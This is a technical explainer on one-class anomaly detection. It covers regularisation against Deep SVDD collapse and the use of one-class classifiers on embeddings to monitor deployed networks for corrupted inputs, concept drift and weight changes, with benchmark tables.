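The threshold d starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold every three epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). After 27 epochs it is 10⁻¹⁰, so by the end of a 30-epoch run the penalty allows almost complete collapse. In preliminary experiments, a small fixed threshold prevented collapse at high learning rates but made useful features much harder to learn.

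The noise regulariser adds a temporary layer trained to predict random yes-or-no labels. Each input gets new labels at every training step, so there is no pattern to learn, but the prediction errors keep pushing the network's outputs in different directions. This disturbs a collapse to a constant output but doesn't rule it out, because the best prediction for a random label is a probability of one half, which a constant network can also make.

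An adaptive weight controls the strength of either regulariser. At each step t, the new weight is

cₜ = 0.9 cₜ₋₁ + 0.05 × (SVDD loss / regulariser's loss).

If both losses are steady, the regulariser's weight settles at the value that makes the weighted regulariser half the SVDD loss. The formula keeps the SVDD loss from dominating early in training. But when the network collapses, the SVDD loss approaches zero, so the regulariser's weight does too.

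Chong and colleagues tested the detectors on damaged images as well as unfamiliar classes. They trained on ordinary pictures of every class and drew random coloured strokes over copies of the test pictures. All the networks started from ResNet-18, an image classifier pretrained on a large collection of photographs. The table shows the AUROC for the one-class objective on VOC2012, which contains photographs, and WikiArt, which contains paintings. The strokes on both were nine units thick.

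| Test | Standard Deep SVDD | With biases, no regulariser | Noise regulariser | Variance regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unfamiliar class | 0.679 | 0.677 | 0.686 | 0.676 |
| CIFAR-10, thin strokes | 0.857 | 0.851 | 0.913 | 0.860 |
| VOC2012, strokes | 0.702 | 0.765 | 0.788 | 0.808 |
| WikiArt, strokes | 0.840 | 0.834 | 0.842 | 0.785 |

This is direct evidence that adding a regulariser can change how well a model detects corrupted inputs, though not always for the better. The gains are also uncertain. On CIFAR-10 strokes, the noise regulariser improved on standard Deep SVDD by 0.056, but the standard deviation of Deep SVDD's results over five runs was 0.071 without the regulariser. With the regulariser, it fell to 0.036.

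The network with biases and no regulariser did surprisingly well for a design prone to collapse, partly because Chong and colleagues used a low learning rate. They also kept the epoch with the best validation result, and the validation data included anomalies. An operator without anomalies could not tell when to stop training. At higher learning rates, every version eventually collapsed, including standard Deep SVDD and both regularised networks.

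### Penalising a steep response

Also in 2020, Hu, Wang and colleagues, in *HRN*, did away with the sphere. Their network has a single output f(x), which training tries to make high for normal inputs. The loss, averaged over the normal data, is

−log sigmoid(f(x)) + λ ‖∇f(x)‖ⁿ.

The gradient ∇f(x) measures how much the output changes when each input value changes slightly. Without the second term, f can grow without limit and may depend on a few features that happen to have large values. This penalty, which Hu and colleagues call holistic regularisation, discourages both.

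The chosen values were λ = 0.1 and n = 12. The large exponent makes the penalty behave almost like a limit on the gradient's length. The penalty is 0.00002 for a gradient of length 0.5, 0.1 for length 1, and about 13 for length 1.5.

It also makes the exact value of λ less important. Suppose that all the normal inputs are the same vector of length 1 and that f is linear. The table gives the length of the gradient that minimises the loss.

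| λ | n = 2 | n = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.82 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.72 |

Raising λ a hundredfold divides the gradient by 13 when n = 2, but reduces it by only a third when n = 12. For λ = 0.1, the idealised gradient is 0.88, close to the 0.872 that Hu and colleagues measured on MNIST. With an ordinary penalty on the weights, they found gradients as large as 9.37.

The gradient penalty alone does not prevent collapse. A constant output has zero gradient, and if the constant is large, the first term is also almost zero. The network in their equations has no bias terms, which rules out the constant solution, as in Deep SVDD.

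Hu and colleagues also scale each image to length 1 and then subtract its mean. The next table shows how the AUROC changed as they added each component.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term only | 0.554 | 0.571 | 0.526 |
| With gradient penalty | 0.809 | 0.761 | 0.553 |
| With gradient penalty and scaling | 0.976 | 0.928 | 0.713 |
| With weight penalty instead of gradient penalty | 0.914 | 0.901 | 0.667 |

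On CIFAR-10, the scaling helped far more than the penalty. But scaling also makes an image at half its original brightness identical to the original, so a detector of corrupted inputs cannot tell them apart at any setting of λ.

### Generating examples just outside the normal data

DROCC turns the task into a two-class problem by generating its own anomalies. Goyal and colleagues assume that normal inputs lie on a thin, smooth surface in the input space, and that most points a short distance from any normal example are anomalous. After some initial training on normal data alone, the method adds random noise to each example. It then adjusts the noise, step by step, to find a point that the network wrongly considers normal, and moves this point to a distance between r and γr from the original. The network learns to accept the example and reject the generated point. The loss for each example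 is

loss(x, normal) + μ × loss(generated point, anomalous),

and training also includes weight decay.

A collapsed network does poorly on this loss, even if it has biases, because it gives both points in a pair the same output. With μ = 1 and the usual cross-entropy loss, a constant output gives a loss of at least 1.39 per pair, while a network that separates the two points in each pair can bring the loss close to zero.

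On CIFAR-10, DROCC had an average AUROC of 0.742, compared with 0.648 for Deep SVDD. When Goyal and colleagues generated the negative points at random instead of searching for difficult ones, the average was 0.693. Roughly half the gain therefore came from having negative points at all, and the rest from searching for difficult ones.

The radius r is the setting most like regularisation strength, because a large radius lets the network accept a wide margin around the normal data. For images, γ was 1, so every generated point lay exactly r from its original. The best radius varied by class, from 8 for aeroplanes to 40 for birds.

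The radius r may affect how DROCC responds to noise. DROCC standardises each input value to a standard deviation of 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so adding independent noise with standard deviation s to each value moves the image about 55s. The noisy image therefore stays inside the radius when s is below about 0.14 at r = 8, or about 0.72 at r = 40. Training never requires the network to reject an image inside the radius, although the network may still reject one. Goyal and colleagues did not test DROCC on noise, so this is an inference from the loss.

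### Learning from labelled anomalies

Training on a few labelled anomalies can also prevent collapse, but the method is then no longer strictly one-class. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) introduced an early version, Deep SAD. Its loss includes the inverse squared distance from the centre for each labelled anomaly, so mapping every input exactly to the centre would make the loss infinite.

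Goyal and colleagues compared Deep SAD with a version of DROCC that learns from labelled anomalies. The normal class was the digit 0 and the labelled anomalies were 1s, but the test also included 0s with half of their pixels masked. With the miss rate limited to 3%, Deep SAD raised false alarms on 9.1% of normal images and the DROCC version on 0.6%. An ordinary two-class network trained only to tell 0 from 1 raised them on 46%. The comparison covers one kind of damage to one digit and does not measure the effect of regularisation strength.

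Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, use two spheres with the same centre. Their method, IMD-AD, tries to put normal inputs inside the smaller one and labelled anomalies outside the larger one. Write A for the squared radius of the smaller sphere and B for the gap between the two squared radii. Training minimises

The training loss is A − νB + (average penalty for normal inputs outside the smaller sphere) / ν₁ + (average penalty for anomalies inside the larger sphere) / ν₂ + weight decay.

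If the network collapses to the centre, the first four terms cannot total less than zero. If it separates the two groups, the total can be negative, because the gap subtracts νB. Weight decay is now useful because it keeps the network from lowering the loss indefinitely by pushing the anomalies ever farther away. The labelled anomalies also make it safer to learn the centre during training, and the method fixes the centre's length at 1 so that it cannot be zero.

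Yang and colleagues place the decision boundary between the spheres and argue that it therefore still works if the smaller sphere has radius zero. But if the network collapses completely, every input gets the same score and no boundary can separate them, so the protection against collapse comes from the labelled anomalies.

They used 10% of all the abnormal training data, though they describe these anomalies as a small set. On CIFAR-10, that is 4,500 images, alongside 5,000 normal ones. The anomalies also came from the same classes as those in the test, so the results are weak evidence about previously unseen faults.

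### What happens when the penalty gets stronger?

Few of these experiments vary the strength of the regularisation and report detection at each value.

| Method | What the experiments varied | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | ν, at 0.01 and 0.1; λ stayed at 10⁻⁶ | Only the better result reported |
| Noise and variance regularisers | A fixed weight of 1 against the adaptive weight | Adaptive weight better in six of eight tests; AUROC changed by −0.061 to +0.056 |
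| HRN | λ from 0 to 1 and n from 1 to 20, on MNIST | Chosen values 0.1 and 12; similar results for n from 10 to 16 |
| DROCC | r and μ, on CIFAR-10 | Detection worse when r was too small or too large |
| IMD-AD | ν, ν₁ and ν₂, on MNIST; λ stayed at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Measured the share of points on the wrong side of each sphere, not AUROC |

DROCC offers the clearest evidence that a middle value works best. Goyal and colleagues found that a very large radius makes the boundary too loose, while a very small one puts the generated points so close to the normal data that the network overfits or becomes hard to train. They show the size of the effect only in graphs, and plot the results for μ without describing a trend.

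The λ chosen in the HRN search is also a middle value, well inside the range from 0 to 1. But Hu and colleagues don't give the AUROC for the other values in the main paper, so the peak could be sharp or almost flat. The gradient table above suggests that it may be fairly flat when n = 12.

Chong and colleagues fixed the two constants in their adaptive weight at 0.9 and 0.5, so their comparison tests the weighting scheme more than its strength. Yang and colleagues raised their settings to check a guarantee similar to the ν-property. The observed shares stayed below the theoretical limits and rose as the limits rose. Yang and colleagues also added the labelled anomalies, the gap and the learned centre one at a time on CIFAR-10. Each addition improved detection, but this experiment did not test regularisation strength either.

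Both middle-value findings concern unfamiliar classes. Whether the same radius or λ would be best for blurred or noisy images is unknown.

### Rankings in 2026 and the role of pretrained features

Yang and colleagues compared nine detectors in 2026. The table shows the AUROC of five of them, including SSLM, an older kernel method that also learns from labelled anomalies.

| Method | Learns from labelled anomalies | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
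|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMD-AD | yes | 0.997 | 0.965 | 0.834 |
| DROCC | no | 1.000 | 0.843 | 0.738 |
| SSLM | yes | 0.874 | 0.862 | 0.709 |
| Deep SVDD | no | 0.948 | 0.903 | 0.648 |
| OCSVM | no | 0.960 | 0.925 | 0.640 |

The plain OCSVM ranked above Deep SVDD when results were averaged over the three image collections. On three tabular datasets, Deep SVDD came last of the nine methods. IMD-AD ranked first overall, but it used labelled anomalies, which gave it an advantage over the methods that had none.

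The baseline results also need some caution. The Deep SVDD results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 match those from 2018 to the decimal, so they probably did not come from new runs. DROCC's perfect score on nine of the ten digits exceeds the roughly 0.97 that its developers reported for the digits 3 and 8. Kernel SVDD scored about 0.76 on MNIST, against 0.96 for the OCSVM. The two methods are equivalent with a Gaussian kernel, so they must have used different kernels or settings.

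*Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (September 2026) points out that IMD-AD is also limited by putting all the normal data into one sphere. The paper proposes using several spheres, and drops both the labelled anomalies and the explicit gap. Several spheres may suit normal data with separate groups, such as daytime and night-time photographs.

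None of the nine detectors in the March comparison used pretrained features, which come from a network already trained on a large image collection. Older results suggest that this is a serious omission. In 2020, Hu and colleagues removed 229 classes resembling those in CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data, then added pretrained features to HRN. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.713 to 0.966, an improvement much larger than the differences between most of the regularisers.

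Pretrained features help more with some kinds of anomaly than others. Chong and colleagues applied an ordinary OCSVM to features from the same ResNet-18 they used to initialise Deep SVDD. On unfamiliar CIFAR-10 classes, the OCSVM scored 0.753 and standard Deep SVDD 0.679, but on images with strokes, the OCSVM scored 0.667 and Deep SVDD 0.857. Chong and colleagues suspect that the pretrained network's pooling layer, which summarises neighbouring values, had discarded some signs of damage. When they removed this layer, the OCSVM generally got better at detecting images with shuffled blocks.

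## How can a one-class classifier monitor a deployed model?

Each hidden layer of a deployed model turns an input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that summarises the input for the model's task. A one-class classifier can use these embeddings as its features instead of learning its own. Training the classifier then cannot make the features collapse, but the classifier can only respond to damage that still shows in the embeddings.

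### Setting up the monitor

The basic procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the deployed model, so that the same input always gives the same embedding.
2. Run normal inputs through the model and record their embeddings at a chosen layer.
3. Fit the one-class classifier to these embeddings.
4. Score a second set of normal inputs and set the threshold. With 10,000 such inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold goes just below the 100th-highest score.
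5. Score each live input and act when the score exceeds the threshold.

The inputs in step 4 should be new to both the detector and the deployed model. A network fits its own training data closely, so the embeddings of its training images may lie nearer to each other than those of new images. A threshold based on the training images would then cause too many false alarms. Lower false-alarm targets also require more held-out inputs. With 10,000 inputs and a target of 1%, the true false-alarm rate will usually be within 0.2 percentage points of the target. With a target of 0.01%, only one of the 10,000 would score above the threshold, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

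Because step 4 sets the threshold separately, ν no longer determines the false-alarm rate, but it still affects how the detector ranks inputs, as in the example with six training points.

The response to a flag depends on the system. Software that labels photographs can withhold the label. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) suggest in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* that a vehicle could switch to a different controller or hand control to a human. If flags keep coming because conditions have permanently changed, the operator may need to retrain the model.

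### Which layer should the detector use?

Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto (2022), in *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks*, argue for monitoring a middle layer of the network, because raw inputs such as images have too many values to compare their distributions directly and the model's output often contains too little information.

Once a layer discards evidence of damage to an input, later layers cannot recover it. For example, suppose a layer averages two neighbouring pixels that both have the value 5, and noise changes them to 4 and 6. The average is still 5, so the noise leaves no trace in the output of this layer or any later one. Damage can still be easier to detect in later layers, because they also discard ordinary variation that would otherwise hide it.

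Malinovskaya and colleagues would normally choose a layer near the output, where the embeddings have the fewest dimensions. Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) favoured an earlier layer in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*. Features near the output separate the known classes from each other, so ten classes form ten clusters, and unfamiliar images can land between them. Abdelzad and colleagues found that at a well-chosen earlier layer, the normal images formed a single cluster with the unfamiliar ones around it.

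This difference could change the effect of regularisation. A wide Gaussian kernel tends to fill the gaps between clusters, which would do more harm near the output than at a layer with only one cluster. Abdelzad and colleagues did not test this, because they used a Gaussian kernel and ν = 0.001 throughout, which allows at most 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR training images to lie outside the boundary.

Their method trains an OCSVM on every layer and keeps the layer whose detector makes the fewest errors on a set of unfamiliar images. A convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each filter, and the method averages the absolute values over each grid. A layer with 64 filters and 32 × 32 grids gives 64 numbers instead of 65,536. Averaging makes the OCSVM practical, but it probably weakens the signal from a small patch of dirt, which changes only a few positions in each grid.

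The second convolutional layer worked best for a small network trained on MNIST and for VGG-16, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the first pooling layer worked best. For a 44-layer ResNet, the best layer was the thirteenth residual layer on CIFAR-10 and the ninth on CIFAR-100, so what counts as an early layer depends on the network.

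The table shows miss rates for VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, with each threshold set to flag 5% of normal images. The confidence baseline uses the model's highest class probability. ODIN rescales the outputs and slightly alters each image to increase differences in confidence. The Mahalanobis method measures distance from each class's average features, allowing for the features' covariance.

| Test images | Confidence | ODIN | Mahalanobis | OCSVM on an early layer |
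|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (objects) | 35.5% | 33.0% | 31.8% | 25.6% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 27.4% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 8.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.4% | 23.7% | 29.6% | 8.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 20.6% | 12.9% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Uniform noise | 25.2% | 40.3% | 6.3% | 0% |

The OCSVM missed the fewest unfamiliar images in every row. When Abdelzad and colleagues altered the images for the OCSVM as well, its miss rate on TinyImageNet fell to 15.9%. However, they tuned the size of the alteration on a fifth of the unfamiliar images, and an operator would not have such images in advance.

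Choosing the layer also required unfamiliar images. Abdelzad and colleagues used TinyImageNet both to choose the layer and to test the detector, so the result in the first row may be too favourable. However, the choice may not depend much on which unfamiliar images are used. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, four sets of unfamiliar images all led to the same layer.

The noise images were pure noise, so detecting them perfectly is weak evidence that a classifier can detect a photograph with a little noise added. The results on these images do show that confidence can fail badly at detecting unusual inputs. For VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, the confidence baseline had an AUROC of 0.125 on Gaussian noise, so the network usually assigned higher confidence to noise than to a real photograph.

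Layers are also hard to compare because their embeddings can differ in scale. In a network with ReLU activations, every value in one layer can double without changing the predictions if the next layer's weights halve. All distances between embeddings in the scaled layer then double, so a Gaussian kernel of width 2 behaves as one of width 1 did before. An experiment that uses the same width at every layer therefore changes the effective regularisation strength along with the layer.

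### Detectors that use only class probabilities

The model's output is the easiest signal to obtain. A classifier of cats and dogs might output 0.9 and 0.1, and a detector can take this list as input. Diers and Pigorsch fit an isolation forest to such lists in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2022). An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random until each point is alone. Points in sparse regions need fewer splits, so a small average number of splits indicates an anomaly.

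They trained EfficientNets, another family of image classifiers, on five datasets and fitted the forest to their outputs on validation images. Each number in the table is an AUROC averaged over six sets of images from other sources.

| Normal data | Classes | Confidence baseline | Isolation forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
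| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Car models | 196 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Cassava leaves | 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Average | | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The isolation forest helped on car models, where the classifier was wrong 34% of the time, but did much worse than plain confidence on CIFAR-100. It adds little when there are only two classes, because the two probabilities sum to 1 and the larger one determines the smaller. The gradient-boosting method did best on average, but it is a two-class classifier, which Diers and Pigorsch trained to separate the outputs on normal images from those on photographs of food.

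Diers and Pigorsch emphasise a different measure, on which the isolation forest beat the confidence baseline by 0.26 to 0.30. They describe it as the number of unfamiliar images that the detector misjudges. But their detailed results for the confidence baseline match the share of all images, normal and unfamiliar, that it misjudges, so the measure depends on how many of each the test contains. With thresholds set to flag 5% of normal images, the isolation forest missed 56% of the unfamiliar ones on average and the baseline missed 51%.

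They kept the default settings of the isolation forest throughout, so the results do not show the effect of regularisation.

### Embedded one-class classification

In *Embedded One-Class Classification for Deep Neural Network Representations* (August 2026), Maboudou-Tchao, Senaratne and colleagues first train a network for its own task, either classification or regression, and then use ordinary SVDD to fit a sphere to the embeddings from one hidden layer. Unlike Deep SVDD, this method leaves the network unchanged while fitting the sphere. A second version uses least-squares SVDD, which also penalises points for lying inside the sphere.

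Maboudou-Tchao and colleagues simulated shifts in the data's mean, its covariance, and both. They held the acceptance rate for normal data at its intended level and compared miss rates, so a detector could not score better by flagging more inputs.

A small example shows why the kind of shift matters. Suppose an embedding has two independent values, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A circle around the origin with radius 2.45 contains 95% of normal inputs. The table shows how often a detector with this boundary flags an input after various changes.

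| Change in the embeddings | Share flagged | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | – |
| The mean moves by 2 | 42% | 58% |
| Both variances double | 22% | 78% |
| The mean moves by 2 and both variances double | 51% | 49% |
| The two values acquire a correlation of 0.9 | 8% | 92% |
| Both variances halve | 0.25% | 99.75% |

The detector is good at detecting changes that move embeddings away from the centre. It hardly responds when the two values become correlated, because most inputs stay at ordinary distances from the centre. If the variances halve, inputs move closer to the centre and the detector flags fewer of them.

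Maboudou-Tchao and colleagues compared their method with detectors based on data depth, density, covariance and isolation, and with deep one-class networks trained end to end. They report that their method was competitive and often had a low miss rate, but that no method was best in every setting. One likely reason is that a detector's performance depends on the type of shift, as in the example. An operator who expects a particular kind of fault should therefore test several detectors on a simulation of it.

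Their abstract lists the embedding layer, the activation function and the network's weights among the things they varied, but not C or the kernel width. The findings therefore support using embeddings, but any conclusion about regularisation strength is an inference.

### When the model itself changes

A monitor on embeddings can also react to changes in the network. Senaratne (2025) gives this as a reason for the method, because when points begin to fall outside the boundary, either the data or the network's parameters may have changed. Maboudou-Tchao and colleagues tested the idea by perturbing the weights directly and by altering the network's training conditions.

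Suppose a neuron computes h = 2x, normal inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the detector accepts embeddings from 2 to 4. If a fault changes the weight from 2 to 3, the embeddings run from 3 to 6, and the detector flags two thirds of the normal inputs. A detector on the raw inputs would not detect the fault, because the inputs have not changed.

The detector misses changes to weights after the monitored layer, however badly they damage the predictions, because they cannot affect the embeddings. An early layer may be better for detecting unfamiliar images, but monitoring it leaves more of the network unmonitored than monitoring a later layer would.

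Some harmless changes will also set off the detector. If two neurons swap places and the next layer's weights swap to match, the network makes the same predictions. But an embedding of (3, 0) becomes (0, 3), which may be far outside the detector's boundary. Retraining can rearrange a network in a similar way, so the operator has to refit the detector and reset its threshold after every model update.

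### Watching a stream instead of single inputs

Concept drift is a change over time in the data that makes a trained model less accurate. It can be too slight to detect in any one input but obvious in a large batch. In the example above, the classifier flags about 50 of every 1,000 normal inputs, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the two values become correlated, it flags about 78, which is four standard deviations more. If the variances halve instead, it flags only two or three, and an operator will notice this only if the monitor also raises an alert when there are too few flags.

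*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) uses an OCSVM in this way. It monitors the ratio

r = number of outliers / number of inliers.

For the batches above, r rises from 50/950, or 0.053, to 78/922, or 0.085. *Task-Sensitive Concept Drift Detector with Constraint Embedding* (2021) instead measures how far each new embedding is from the centres of the known classes. One of its detectors keeps an exponential moving average of these distances, which gives less weight to older inputs. Neither method needs the correct labels for new inputs.

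Malinovskaya and colleagues use a control chart, a tool from factory quality control that plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit. They compare each new embedding with past embeddings of the class the model predicted, and rank it by how central it is among them. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But an embedding can be unusual for its predicted class either because the data have changed or because the model has mistaken one known class for another, and without labels, a single alarm is not enough to tell which.

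In her dissertation, *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data Using One-Class Classification*, Senaratne (2026) applies least-squares SVDD to embeddings of three streams that Maboudou-Tchao and colleagues also use: the Internet Firewall dataset, the ELEC2 records of an electricity market, and SINE1, a synthetic stream. She reports that the method detects both gradual and abrupt changes, often earlier than established methods.

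On a real stream such as ELEC2, it can be hard to tell a premature alarm from a false one, because nobody recorded exactly when each change began. SINE1 has known change points, but in its usual form a sine curve separates two classes, and the labels swap sides while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. The distribution of a frozen network's embeddings then stays the same too, so a detector can find the change only if the monitoring uses the labels or the network is retrained on them. Embeddings alone are better suited to detecting corrupted inputs, because corruption changes what the network receives.

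### Combining evidence from successive frames

Cai and Koutsoukos, at Vanderbilt University, designed a monitor for cameras on vehicles. They note that a detector that judges one frame at a time tends to raise many false alarms. Their method first turns each anomaly score into a p-value, using a calibration set of normal images held back from training:

p = share of calibration images that score at least as high as the new one.

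If 50 of 1,000 calibration images score as high as the new frame or higher, p is 0.05. The method then combines the last N p-values into one number,

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε,

where the product runs over the N frames. Small p-values make M large. The integral averages over the setting ε, so the operator does not have to choose it. For independent normal frames, the average value of M is 1, and M exceeds 100 at most 1% of the time.

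The table gives M for three windows of ten frames.

| p-values in the window | M |
|---|---|
| All ten are 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Nine are 0.5 and one is 0.001 | 0.7 |
| All ten are 0.05 | about 2,100 |

With a threshold of 100, only the last window triggers the alarm. A rule that flags any single frame with p below 0.01 would instead catch the one extremely unusual frame and miss the run of ten moderately unusual ones.

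With this formula, a frame that scores higher than every calibration image has a p of zero and makes M infinite, so it sets off the alarm by itself. A common fix is to count the new frame as part of the calibration set, which keeps p above zero.

Consecutive video frames are also far from independent. A shadow that makes one normal frame look strange will probably affect the next few, so the 1% limit does not strictly hold. Cai and Koutsoukos recommend choosing the window length by measuring how strongly successive anomaly scores are correlated.

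They use this window with Deep SVDD. Their other detector is a variational autoencoder, a network that can produce many slightly different reconstructions of the same image. It computes a p-value from each reconstruction and combines them into M for a single frame. A running total called CUSUM then adds up the evidence over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Mₜ − δ).

The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold. With δ = 2 and a threshold of 10, a single frame with M = 6 raises S to 4. If M then returns to 0.5, S falls back to zero within three frames. Three successive frames with M = 6 raise S to 4, 8 and then 12, which sets off the alarm.

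An image can also look unusual in a region that has no effect on the model, such as a patch of sky. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore use saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of the image contributes to the model's output, to give more weight to the parts that contribute most. This brings the detector closer to flagging only damage that causes the model to make errors. However, the map is computed from that same model, so damage that causes errors in the output could also make the map wrong.

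Cai and Koutsoukos tested their detectors on a simulated car that used a network to estimate the distance to an obstacle and brake in time. Heavy simulated rain could make the estimate so wrong that the car crashed. They report that the detectors raised the alarm in less than a second, with very few false alarms. This is direct evidence that a one-class detector can warn of corrupted inputs, but it doesn't show how regularisation strength affects the warning.

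### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a monitor examines one million inputs, 1,000 of them corrupted. It detects 95% of the corrupted inputs and has a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted inputs | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Normal inputs | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, about 9%, are right. For half of the flags to be right at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

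Published tests can hide this problem because they often contain as many anomalies as normal inputs. In one such test, by Abdelzad and colleagues, their early-layer OCSVM detected 74.4% of the TinyImageNet images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so about 94% of its flags were correct. If only one input in 1,000 were unfamiliar, the same detector would produce 744 correct flags and 49,950 false ones per million inputs, so only 1.5% of its flags would be correct.

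Combining successive inputs helps if corruption lasts. For example, the 1,000 corrupted inputs might be ten stretches of 100 video frames, each caused by a splash of mud, and the monitor might sound an alarm only after three flags in a row. If errors in different frames are independent, three false flags in a row will occur about once in a million normal frames, while the monitor is almost certain to detect every splash. The operator would get about ten correct alarms and one false one.

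In practice, false alarms tend to come in runs, so the improvement would be smaller. The rule also fails if the corrupted inputs are isolated, as they might be when strangers upload one photograph each. A damaged photograph would then set off the alarm only if the classifier also happened to flag its neighbours by mistake, so the monitor would miss nearly all the damaged photographs. For such inputs, the operator has to lower the false-alarm rate for single images or make the response to a flag easy, for example by asking for another photograph.

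## How well are corrupted inputs detected?

A test of corruption detection mixes clean and damaged images of familiar objects, and the detector has to flag the damaged ones. Many published results on corrupted images come from a different test, in which every image is damaged and the detector has to flag the unfamiliar objects. A detector that ignored damage completely would find unfamiliar objects as well in damaged images as in clean ones, but its AUROC for telling damaged images from clean ones would be 0.5.

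Hardly any studies report results by corruption type and severity for detectors trained only on normal data. The most detailed figures come from detectors trained with corrupted examples, so applying them to one-class classifiers requires some inference.

### How graded corruption sets are made

In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced CIFAR-10-C, a set of damaged copies of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) lists 19 types of corruption in the set, in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital faults), each at five levels of severity. Each original therefore has 95 damaged copies, which makes 950,000 images in all.

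A short program produces each type of damage. For Gaussian noise, it adds an independent random number to every pixel value, and higher levels use a wider spread of random numbers. For Gaussian blur, it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and higher levels use a wider neighbourhood. The training images stay clean.

The damaged copies show the same scenes as the originals, so a detector cannot do well just by recognising unfamiliar objects. But the severity levels are comparable only within one type of corruption, because the designers chose the settings for each type separately. Level 3 fog may do much more or less harm than level 3 noise. Each copy also has only one fault, whereas a real image may have several at once, such as when a camera with a dirty lens is used in the rain at dusk.

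CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic-sign images, has 12 types of image corruption at five levels of severity and combines real and simulated conditions. It includes problems that matter for vehicles, such as a dirty lens, haze and video encoding errors.

### Results by type and severity

Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet classifier on undamaged images and compared two ways of using it to detect corruption. One is the Mahalanobis method, the distance-based detector that Abdelzad and colleagues also tested. The other, the gradient method, computes how much the classifier's weights would have to change to fit a made-up label that includes every class. Inputs that the learned features describe poorly tend to need larger changes. A small second network learns to separate the gradients of clean images from those of corrupted ones, so the gradient method is a two-class detector.

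The tables give detection accuracy, the share of correct decisions when clean and corrupted images are equally common, so guessing would score 50%. On CIFAR-10-C, the gradient method averaged more than 98% for every type of corruption, so the Mahalanobis results are more informative.

| CIFAR-10-C, Mahalanobis method | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Average of five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 91.1% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
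| Gaussian blur | 87.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 90.9% | 97.1% | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| Fog | 89.6% | 96.6% | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| JPEG compression | 88.0% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 88.9% |
| Snow | 87.0% | 88.2% | 89.2% | 88.7% |
| Brightness | 84.1% | 83.5% | 83.8% | 83.7% |

More severe damage is usually easier to detect. However, the Mahalanobis method did no better on the strongest changes in brightness than on the weakest, and its accuracy on changes in colour saturation fell from 87.2% to 83.7%.

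The traffic signs were much harder. Each cell in the next table gives the Mahalanobis result first and the gradient result second.

| CURE-TSR | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | 70.4% / 89.6% | 100% / 99.2% | 100% / 98.8% |
| Rain | 74.8% / 93.8% | 93.1% / 96.3% | 96.6% / 97.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 61.7% / 75.2% | 87.5% / 86.6% | 92.3% / 89.6% |
| Dirty lens | 53.4% / 50.5% | 57.8% / 75.0% | 95.3% / 94.5% |
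| Noise | 53.7% / 50.2% | 59.4% / 73.9% | 75.6% / 87.7% |
| Shadow | 62.4% / 56.5% | 54.3% / 65.6% | 63.3% / 72.1% |
| Encoding errors | 56.2% / 72.1% | 55.6% / 79.3% | 56.1% / 84.3% |

Neither method did much better than guessing on the lightest dirt or the lightest noise. For dirt, the Mahalanobis method scored only 67.5% at level 4 but 95.3% at level 5. A car with this monitor would get a dependable warning only when the lens was very dirty, and hardly any warning of encoding errors at any level.

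The same two methods did far better on CIFAR-10-C, so high scores on that set are weak evidence that a method will work on a road camera. One possible reason is that uncorrupted traffic-sign images vary more, which makes small changes harder to detect.

### Is lost detail harder to detect than added noise?

Some one-class detectors should respond very differently to blur, which removes detail, than to noise, which adds it. For example, a simple reconstruction detector might rebuild each pair of neighbouring pixels as their average. A clean pair (4, 6) becomes (5, 5), with a squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. If noise changes the pair to (2, 8), the reconstruction is still (5, 5), but the error rises to 18. If blur changes the pair to (5, 5), the error falls to 0.

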